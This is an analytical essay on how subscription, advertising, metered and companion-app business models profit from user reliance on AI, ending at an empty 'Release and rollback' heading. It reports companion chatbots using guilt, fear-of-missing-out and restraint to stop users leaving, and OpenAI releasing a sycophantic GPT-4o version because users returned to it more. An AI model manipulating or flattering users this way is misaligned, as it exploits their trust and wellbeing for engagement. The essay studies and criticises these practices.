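# Engagement and retention business models that reward user reliance on AI assistants

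## How AI assistants earn money from reliance, and who pays when it goes wrong

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out longer tasks for people. The companies behind them sell monthly subscriptions, show adverts next to the conversation, or charge by the amount of work the model does. In each case, they do better when people come back. Mostly this is just how a useful product makes money. But assistants make mistakes that users often fail to notice, and a customer who trusts the product too much pays the same as one who trusts it for good reason. When misplaced trust leads to harm, much of it falls on the user or on someone who never used the product.

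### What counts as too much reliance

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) defines reliance as a human decision or action that considers an AI's recommendation. Suppose a woman with a cold asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her cold remedy. The assistant says yes, and she relies on that answer by taking both. If the remedy already contains ibuprofen, she has taken a double dose. She has overrelied, because she acted on a wrong answer. If she did so because she thinks assistants never make mistakes about common medicines, she also overtrusts the assistant, meaning she has more confidence in it than its reliability supports.

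Overtrust is an attitude and overreliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. The woman might doubt the answer and take the tablets anyway, because the pharmacy is shut and her head hurts.

Trust dampening is design that deliberately lowers a user's trust when it exceeds what the system deserves. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) took the idea from research on how couples manage trust and applied it to people who work with robots. Their methods include warning that the machine may perform badly in current conditions, reporting low confidence, stating what the machine cannot do, and showing people what a failure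 looks like. For the woman with the cold, it would be enough to add one sentence saying that many cold remedies already contain a painkiller, so she should read the label first.

Relying on the assistant can be sensible, depending on how often it is wrong. With invented numbers, if it gets one such question in 1,000 wrong and a wrong answer costs her $200 in misery and medical bills, skipping the label costs her 20 cents on average. Two minutes of her time are probably worth more than that, so she is right not to read it. If the assistant gets one in 20 wrong, skipping the label costs her $10 on average and she should read it. But she skips it in both cases, and she has no easy way of knowing the error rate.

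The example also shows why the definition of overreliance matters. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on AI-assisted decisions usually counts a person as overrelying when she accepts an output that turns out to be mistaken or damaging. By that standard, even the sensible user of the excellent assistant overrelies once in 1,000 questions. A looser standard, relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, includes careless habits whether or not they have caused harm yet. The looser standard matters more for business models, because a company shapes users' habits but seldom individual answers.

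Relying too little on AI also hurts users. Ibrahim and colleagues describe people who lose the benefit of a system because they ignore its accurate recommendations or avoid it altogether after seeing it make a mistake.

Heavy use does not show that something has gone wrong. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, most of whom described a functional dependence, in which the tools had become routine because they saved effort. Some turned to the model before documentation or colleagues but still checked its output. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI and followed up a year later. What people used it for, in particular managing their feelings, explained far more of the later problematic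 use than how often they used it. Both studies are small and rely on self-reports. Still, they suggest that engagement figures, such as messages sent or days active, should not be read as a measure of harm, or by companies as a measure of benefit.

### Three ways of charging

Companies mix their sources of income. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), for example, lists adverts combined with a low subscription fee as a revenue model. The incentives are easier to see when each source is considered separately.

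Under a flat subscription, one more hour of use brings in nothing and costs the company the computing power behind the answers. For any given month the ideal subscriber is like the ideal gym member, who pays and stays at home. People who stay at home eventually cancel, though, so the hour has an indirect value as part of the habit that produces next month's payment. (OpenAI has said that it looks at whether ChatGPT users come back.)

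When a user doesn't check an assistant's answer, the company's gain depends on how she would have checked it. If she would have asked the assistant to review its answer, the company saves some computing. If she would have read a medicine's label or called a pharmacist, the company saves nothing directly, but it avoids the risk that she finds a mistake and cancels. It also loses the chance that the check confirms the answer and gives her a reason to stay. So a company with an accurate assistant should be fairly comfortable with users checking its answers, and the less accurate the assistant is, the more the company gains when they don't.

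With advertising, an extra hour of use earns money straight away because it creates more places to put adverts. The company keeps whatever the adverts earn above the cost of computing. It also gains when a shopper doesn't check a recommendation, because she stays in the conversation instead of leaving to compare products, and a recommendation she takes at face value is presumably worth more to the advertiser. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a platform that sets the quality of its answers, the quantity of adverts and the subscription price together. In this model, better answers raise advertising revenue, since an assistant that can identify what a shopper wants can also match adverts to her more closely, but adverts reduce the value of the answers.

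That second effect limits how far the company can go. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which an advertising label on a product reduced users' trust in the AI, even when they had explicitly asked about that product. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said that adverts would make them less willing to use personalisation. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) derives a cutoff rule from the same tension, under which the platform should show an advert only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one, counting both the users who stay and the users who later subscribe. Even a company that cares only about money will therefore hold some adverts back. This protects the user's goodwill, but it doesn't help a user who is content but mistaken.

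Under metered usage, the customer pays per token, the small unit of text in which models read and write. Anthropic charges businesses this way for access to its Claude models. The seller therefore earns more when the model works longer, as long as the price covers the computing. The seller also earns from checks the model does, such as reviewing its own code or running another round of tests. But when an employee reads through the output, the seller earns nothing and the next job waits until she has finished.

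Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the time people need to read and check results will limit the use of AI agents, because the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result depends on human hours. If they are right, a seller of metered work earns the most when its customers use more tokens and fewer people to check the work. Catalini and colleagues regard this as a trap. Models share blind spots, so one model's approval of another's work can create unwarranted confidence.

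*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) traces the pull towards engagement at the user's expense partly to income that depends on attention and retention, and partly to the standard practice of training models on human ratings of their answers, which has this effect however the company charges. Ibrahim and colleagues note that human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Even a company that gives its assistant away could therefore end up with one that sounds too sure of itself.

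### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A company earns a margin of $10 a month on each subscriber, and 5% of subscribers cancel every month (the churn rate). If that rate is constant, the average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and is worth $200. The company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of the assistant. The new version sounds more confident and leaves out most reminders to check its answers. Churn falls to 4% with this version, so the average stay rises to 1/0.04 = 25 months and the company gains $50 per subscriber.

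Suppose the new version also does $80 of expected harm per user. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal; one user in 1,000 losing $80,000 would give the same average. Let *s* be the share of this harm that comes back to the company, through refunds, damages or lost business. The company gains $50 and pays $80 × *s*, so if it looks only at profit it refrains when

80*s* > 50, or *s* > 0.625.

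A company that pays for less than 62.5% of the harm goes ahead with encouraging reliance, even though each $50 of extra profit comes with $80 of harm. In general, the threshold is the monthly margin per user times the increase in the number of months a user is expected to stay, divided by the expected harm.

Nobody knows what *s* is for a real assistant, but there is some reason to think it is low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, including overreliance. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and put the greatest responsibility for acting on developers and governing bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this sort of mismatch a form of moral hazard, in which the party that can reduce a risk does not bear the resulting harm. However, the survey gathered expert opinion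 across a whole field and did not estimate *s* for any one product.

The example leaves out quite a lot, including what users get from the five extra months. If the assistant is worth $6 a month to a subscriber beyond what she pays, she gains $30, which together with the company's $50 equals the $80 harm. If it is worth more than that, the change does more good than harm overall, and a company that had to bear the full $80 might wrongly reject it. The $30 is real if she stayed because the assistant helped her more, but if she stayed because it seemed more reliable than it was, she may be getting much less than she thinks.

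The extra months also come at the end of the subscription, so the income from them is worth less today. If the company discounts future income at 1% a month, the gain shrinks from $50 to about $34 and the threshold falls to about 0.42.

Errors can also damage a seller's reputation. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a customer who pays a seller every period and leaves for good after a single hallucination (a fabricated output). The seller decides how much effort to put into verification, which the customer can't see. More effort means fewer hallucinations, and the prospect of future payments makes the effort worthwhile. If one in 100 of the invented company's subscribers left each month because of a bad error, churn would return to about 5% and the whole gain would be lost. Microsoft seems to see the commercial danger. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which looks at how the largest companies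 respond to AI risks, quotes documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot that lists loss of trust and product abandonment among the possible results of overreliance.

The hallucination model assumes that customers always notice the hallucination, but overreliance consists largely of not noticing errors. The woman who took a double dose may have a sore stomach and never connect it with the assistant. A company's reputation suffers only from errors that people find, so the company has less reason to prevent the others.

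*Trust or Check?* (2026) models a repeated game between users and developers in which checking takes effort and trust means checking less often. Developers tend to supply safe systems when checking is fairly easy and unsafe behaviour brings a meaningful penalty. But the model also has a stable long-run outcome in which unsafe systems are popular, which is the main concern here. The model represents the penalty as a single number and doesn't specify who would impose it.

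Competition could push companies toward or away from caution. Errors cost a company more when disappointed users can switch to a rival's more careful assistant. But restraint also costs more when a rival's assistant is more agreeable, because some of the users the company chose not to win over with false confidence will go there instead.

### Externalities, internalities and the missing bargain

An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it and that the price does not reflect. An economist would object to calling the whole $80 an externality, because the paying user is inside the transaction. If she foresaw the harm, she would treat it as part of the price. Spread over 25 months, it comes to $3.20 a month, and she would want to pay that much less or would go elsewhere. The company's margin would drop to $6.80 a month, and a 25-month subscriber would bring in $170,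 less than the $200 the company would earn by leaving the assistant unchanged. It would therefore leave the assistant unchanged even without a lawsuit, at *s* = 0.

The problem is that users fail to foresee the full harm. Economists call the result an internality, a cost that people impose on themselves because they misjudge it when they choose. Suppose users foresee only some fraction of the $80 harm and demand a discount to match. The company then refrains only if that fraction exceeds 0.625, the same threshold as before. If the company also bears a quarter of the harm directly, it refrains only if users foresee more than half of the rest.

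People seem to misjudge the risk when they ask AI about health. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI and has found that they generally overtrust it on medical matters. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) treats overtrust as the human baseline, based on its authors' experiments with grave decisions, and argues that AI systems should gauge and counter it. Neither finding shows how much of the potential harm an ordinary subscriber considers when deciding whether to pay. Some people overestimate the danger, which loses the company a sale.

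Unlike customers, third parties have no bargain with the company. Suppose the woman passes on the advice and her elderly father takes the double dose. He has no contract with the company, sees no price and has no subscription to cancel, so even if he understood the risk perfectly, it would not change what the company earns. His daughter may protect him because she cares about him, but a business that uses an assistant to produce work for strangers has a weaker motive to protect them.

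Catalini and colleagues argue that companies that deploy AI agents without verifying their output keep the savings, while the errors spread to everyone who depends on the work. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output passes every measurable test and still misses what people wanted. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate the size of the harm.

The distinction affects which remedies work. Better information can shrink an internality, since a user who understands the risk will check the assistant's answers more or pay less for it. Better information does little for the father, who needs either his daughter to be more careful or a rule, such as legal liability, that makes someone who could have prevented the harm pay for it.

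### What it would cost to dampen trust

Trust dampening is the obvious way to give users that information. In the worked example, putting the reminders back and letting the assistant sound less certain would return churn to 5% and cost the company $50 per user. A company funded by advertising would lose money because conversations would be shorter and recommendations less persuasive. A company that sells metered work would get fewer jobs from its customers, though it would recover part of the money if they paid for extra automated checks.

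Dampening a user's trust with warnings does more harm when it is done badly. De Visser and colleagues treat it as a signal detection problem, in which the machine predicts whether it is about to fail and can either miss a failure or give a false alarm. A warning prepares the user for a real failure, but a warning before a success makes the machine look worse than it is, and repeated false alarms may lower trust that was well placed. An assistant that is wrong twice in 100 answers and attaches a warning to all of them raises 98 false alarms. To raise fewer, it would have to identify which answers are doubtful, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models do not express their uncertainty reliably.

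The benefits are still real. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reported that first-person expressions of uncertainty, self-critiques by the AI, and explanations that help people verify an answer all reduce overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested something closer to true dampening. Participants made 30 decisions with an AI's help and reported their trust after each one, and the assistant adapted its behaviour to their current level of trust. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. People who decide better with a product have a reason to keep paying for it, so the $50 leaves out part of the financial effect. But experiments of this kind measure decisions, not the retention that a product manager looks at.

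Companies' actual behaviour is partly visible in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025, and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was no substitute for a professional. The share fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For questions about medicines and their interactions, it was only 0.3% to begin with. The decline varied between models. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached a disclaimer to 68.8% of its chest X-ray readings, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 attached none.

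Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping the disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users, and says "it's increasing the usage". He adds that a company that leaves users to judge the advice frees itself from the obligation to get it right. He is inferring the companies' motives from outside, and the study cannot confirm his explanation. Sharma and colleagues say that they could not determine what changed inside the models. They also found that, for medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, which would be consistent with companies simply thinking the warnings less necessary. And they did not count advice to see a doctor, which arguably helps a patient more than a stock phrase about being an AI.

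Peters and Visser put some of the blame on their own field. They say research on explainable AI has mostly treated more trust as the goal, even though explanations are just as useful for showing people when not to trust a system. They want designers to aim for "healthy distrust" alongside trust. Their criticism needs some qualification, because *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that 45% of the articles with a user study focused on detecting overtrust, and that researchers tended to overlook undertrust. According to the review, companies and universities have produced plenty of guidelines for calibrating trust, but too little effort has gone into putting them into practice.

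That suggests the neglect has less to do with ignorance than with who makes the decisions. Tech Policy Press' *AI trustwashing changes how consumers judge credibility* recommends adding a little friction, such as a short prompt that highlights uncertainty, but concedes that providers may be reluctant to do so. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes that developers separate the teams responsible for retention from the teams that control training, evaluation and the thresholds for intervention, which would take the decision away from the people with the strongest reason to refuse.

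## Companion apps built to prolong conversation

A companion app offers an AI character for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.ai, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz let people talk to a wide range of characters. The conversation itself is the product in all of these apps, so it has no natural end, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a medicine can leave once she has her answer.

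Overreliance is also harder to define here, because there is often no wrong answer to detect. Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional overreliance" for leaning on an AI in a way that becomes compulsive, replaces contact with other people or weakens the user's own judgment. They analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.ai and Replika, excluding pure role-play, and found at least one such behaviour in 63.2% of the conversations and signs of harm in 10.5%. People who donate their chats are probably not typical, and some harms, such as no longer seeing friends, would not show up in a transcript unless the user mentioned them. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat every sign of attachment as harm.

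### How the apps earn money

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes Talkie, named all three in its Hong Kong listing document. MiniMax had about 119,700 paying users in 2023 and about 1.77 million in the first nine months of 2025. Paying users grew faster than monthly users, although both counts include MiniMax's other consumer products.

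As with assistants, longer chats make room for more adverts, and a habit of chatting keeps subscribers paying. More time in the app also creates more chances to sell in-app purchases, where a small payment buys the next thing the user wants in a conversation. Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), works largely this way. According to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), it sells subscriptions for 25 yuan a month (under $4), as well as story chapters and a virtual currency called "cat food" at 1 yuan per 100 units. The article compares this to games and online novels, where people keep paying because they have already put time and emotion into them. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan (about $140) in three months.

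### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, tuned its chatbot for engagement. The models are primitive by today's standards, but companies rarely publish this kind of work, and the paper openly treats engagement and entertainment as the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot.

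The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then placed a much smaller reward model between the chatbot and the user to estimate the probability that a reply was engaging, given the conversation so far.

Training the reward model required millions of labeled replies, and the labels came from user behavior. In the main version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, and as unengaging otherwise. Another version counted a reply as good unless the user pressed the app's retry button, which asks for a different reply. Other rewards were based on star ratings, but users had given the full four stars to 84.3% of the messages they rated, and these rewards lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

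GPT-J wrote four candidate replies to each user message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This process did not train GPT-J.

The company A/B tested the method on its own users. Short tests ran for at least twelve hours and compared mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues gave different versions of the chatbot to separate groups of at least 10,000 new users and followed them for thirty days. Day-30 retention is the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The table compares the chatbot using each of three rewards with the same chatbot using none.

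| The reward model favours replies after which the user... | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| keeps talking and does not press retry | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of ordinary users were still chatting on day 30, about 13% would be with the best version.

According to the paper's abstract, the method makes conversations up to 70% longer, which raises retention by more than 30%. But in the table, the version that kept 30.3% more users lengthened their conversations by only 16.8%. The retry reward barely lengthened conversations, yet it kept about twice as many extra users as the reward for continuing the conversation. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the order could change if the experiment were repeated. Still, people seem to have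 come back mainly because they got replies they didn't want to replace, which is close to an ordinary idea of quality, and less because the chat was prolonged.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the extra conversation was good for users. They also could not tell from their reward whether a user stayed because she was enjoying herself or because she found it hard to stop.

### What the apps reply to a goodbye

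De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when somebody tries to leave, which is when the two kinds of user are easiest to tell apart. They first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations.

They then audited six companion apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After GPT-4o had exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, 1,200 times in all. (The abstract calls these "real farewells", but they were scripted, and only the replies were real.) Two coders sorted the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie,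 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the rate across these five apps, or 374 of 1,000 replies. The coders found no manipulation in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31%.

The coders distinguished six tactics. The table gives each one's share of the 374 manipulative replies, followed by results from two experiments described below.

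| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
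| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Speaks as if the user cannot leave without permission | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral farewell, for comparison | Lets the user go | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |

The audit does not prove that companies designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues say that some platforms actively exploit the farewell, but they leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, from developers' instructions or as a side effect of fine-tuning. It could plausibly come from fiction, since a model trained on a lot of romantic drama may well write a character who grabs the user by the arm. On three of the apps, the researchers also picked popular characters, some of which may be clingy on purpose.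 Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its staff had published a method for prolonging conversations. A company that sees such replies and leaves them in because they work is still at fault.

Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without them. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter includes a social purpose), and at the time of the study it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons. Any of these differences could explain their absence, but one app is too few to tell which.

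### Why people stayed

The paper's abstract reports experiments with 3,300 nationally representative US adults. There were three, and only the second and third used representative samples.

In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics taken from the audit, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The strongest was the fear-of-missing-out hook, in which the companion said it had one more thing to say. People who received it sent 3.60 further messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a neutral reply. The claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from these message counts, although their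 ratio is nearer 16.

The multiple is so large mainly because almost nobody keeps writing after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook extended chats by about three messages and 82 seconds, among paid participants who had first used the companion that day. If it had the same effect every evening for a year, it would add more than eight hours per user. Nobody has tested whether it still works the tenth time, when the user knows what the "one more thing" is likely to be.

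De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how the reply had made them feel, and tested which feelings statistically explained the extra activity. Neither enjoyment nor guilt did. Curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out hook. Anger explained the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, because angry users wrote short, sharp replies and left. In 75.4% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite, but an engagement dashboard would count all of this activity as use.

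The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the fear-of-missing-out hook again after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The hook worked equally well after both. Participants who got it were clearly more curious than those who got a neutral reply, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than the others did. So the hook can work even on new users who aren't attached to the app.

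### What manipulation costs the company

The third experiment tested whether an app's reply to a goodbye could harm the company behind it. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange from an invented app and asked whether they would stop using it, whether they would warn others and whether the company should be liable. Restraint and emotional neglect had worse results than a neutral reply on every measure. On a scale of 0 to 100, the intention to quit was 45.6 after a neutral reply, 73.8 after restraint and 70.0 after emotional neglect. Perceived liability rose from 58 to about 76 for both. Pressure to respond raised the intention to quit but not perceived liability, while premature exit raised perceived liability but not the intention to quit.

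The fear-of-missing-out hook was by far the best at keeping people in the chat, and it had no significant downside on any measure. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but the difference apparently didn't bother them. A company that dropped whatever annoyed its customers would remove the possessive replies and keep this hook.

These were reactions to a screenshot, and people who say they would quit an imaginary app may tolerate a lot from one they like. Still, the pattern fits other research on what users notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Participants readily spotted blatant manipulation such as faked authority, but often missed flattery and politeness used to steer them, or mistook these for normal chatbot behaviour. Concern for reputation therefore gives companies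 less reason to avoid subtle manipulation than blatant manipulation, just as it gives them less reason to fix factual errors that users never discover.

### A month with a model that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the model's whole manner, rather than a single farewell message, and followed people for four weeks.

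The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it writes to push its behaviour in one direction. They trained theirs on pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other reserved. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, made it joke, simulate emotion, claim experiences of its own and take a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. Multiplying the vector by different numbers adjusts the strength of the effect, and users can't undo it by asking the model to behave differently. The trial used five multipliers: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

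The participants were 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. Each was randomly assigned one dose and talked to that version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Two more random assignments determined whether they discussed their own lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

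The results below compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones, on scales of 0 to 100.

- **Appeal.** People found the relationship-seeking model 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They never found it more helpful.
- **Attachment.** They were 6.0 points sadder that the week's conversations were over and felt 10.3 points better understood. Reliance, meaning that they wanted to bring it their problems between sessions or acted on its advice, was 2.7 points higher.
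- **Wish to continue.** They rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this a month later.
- **Wellbeing.** Emotional health did not differ at all (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and social health did not differ significantly. The model did lift people's mood slightly just after a conversation, but this faded over the month.

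The interval on emotional health is narrow, so the trial would have detected even a modest average benefit or harm from a month of companion use. It provides much less evidence about people who are already in trouble, or who talk to a companion for two hours a day instead of ten minutes.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern known from research on addiction. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less, and estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one more person falls into this group. For people who also discussed their own lives, the estimate is one more for every 11. I would treat this finding cautiously because "wanting" was measured by one question about sadness that the week's conversations had ended, and most of the rise came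 in the final week, when participants were about to lose a pleasant routine that paid them. The higher interest in future companionship is better evidence because it came from a separate question and held after adjusting for what people had said before the trial.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5, and the full dose put people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the median 2025 model scored about +0.28, and scores were trending upwards. A company that kept whichever version users preferred could drift towards the dose that produces the most attachment without intending to. Its models would also become more sycophantic, since sycophancy rose steadily with the dose.

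### Whether longer sessions bring profit

Long sessions evidently don't ensure that users stay, which complicates the argument's assumption so far that a company gains when people talk for longer. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms, yet lose many of their users over time. Chai's results also suggest that session length and retention are different things.

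Character.ai is the best test case because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and had to disclose its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from adverts, together about 44 cents per monthly user. It was losing $8–9 million a month.

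Much of the money went on computing. According to court papers cited in *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. That is about $7 million a month, which is more than its entire revenue in August. If every conversation had been 10% longer, with the same number of users and subscribers, and advertising revenue and computing spending had both risen in proportion, the company would have earned another $0.25 million a month but spent another $0.7 million, leaving it $0.45 million a month worse off.

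That calculation is rough. Some of the computing bill may not depend on how much people chat, and advertising revenue had grown fivefold in thirteen months, so it might eventually have covered the computing costs. Rijo also points out that the filing doesn't specify whether the 120 minutes dates from before or after the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. But adverts would have had to earn almost three times as much per conversation to cover the computing. Unlike a social network, which can show another post at almost no cost, a companion app has to generate every reply, and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that its computing costs rise with every conversation.

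Optimising for engagement can also raise costs. Chai's method generates four candidate replies and discards three, so a conversation that is 16.8% longer costs roughly 4.7 times as much to generate. Irvine and colleagues found that 16 candidates made conversations even longer, but they stayed with four, partly because of the cost and partly because slower replies drove users away.

Maoxiang's users spend an average of 14.8 minutes a day in the app, according to Huxiu, about an eighth of Character.ai's figure. The app has taken more than $22 million through Apple's store since March 2024, mostly with between one and two million monthly users. That is very roughly 35 to 70 cents per user per month before counting Android or adverts, so Maoxiang probably earns at least as much per user as Character.ai did. The markets differ, and Huxiu reports Maoxiang's revenue but not its profit. Still, revenue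 seems to depend on whether users reach a point where they want to pay, which can happen within a quarter of an hour.

A company that loses money on every hour of free use has a reason to cut chats short for people who will never pay, which might benefit some of them. But it has an equally strong reason to focus on the few users who are attached enough to keep paying, and they are the most likely to have a problem with dependence.

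Long sessions can also bring in money before a company makes a profit, because investors fund growth. Character.ai raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*), but in January 2024 its subscriptions still brought in only $0.6 million a month. Lawsuits over harm to young users and pressure from regulators later helped scare off investors. The company therefore bore some of the cost of the harm, although Koebler reports that the company itself said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

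In December 2026, Character.ai announced a buyer for its app, brand and models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). State regulators are opposing the sale, which still has to go before the court. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, so the total price works out to about $1.50 per account.

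## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

People mostly use ChatGPT as a tool, but in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version behaved more like a companion. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them without good reason. The company published two explanations, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Together these accounts give outsiders a rare view of how OpenAI came to choose the flattering version.

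### How OpenAI chose the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to help it develop moneymaking products and now runs ChatGPT. Turley said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it has since bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial because OpenAI had until then judged its demonstrations by how impressive they were, and some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used them. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

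OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful. It also states that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, which sets it apart from a companion app that tries to lengthen each session. But people may also return to an assistant because it flatters them, and a return rate doesn't distinguish these users from those the assistant helped.

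For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the employees nor OpenAI gave the size of the difference or the length of the test.

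HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder version, in which some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and some worried more about its tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

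### Release and rollback

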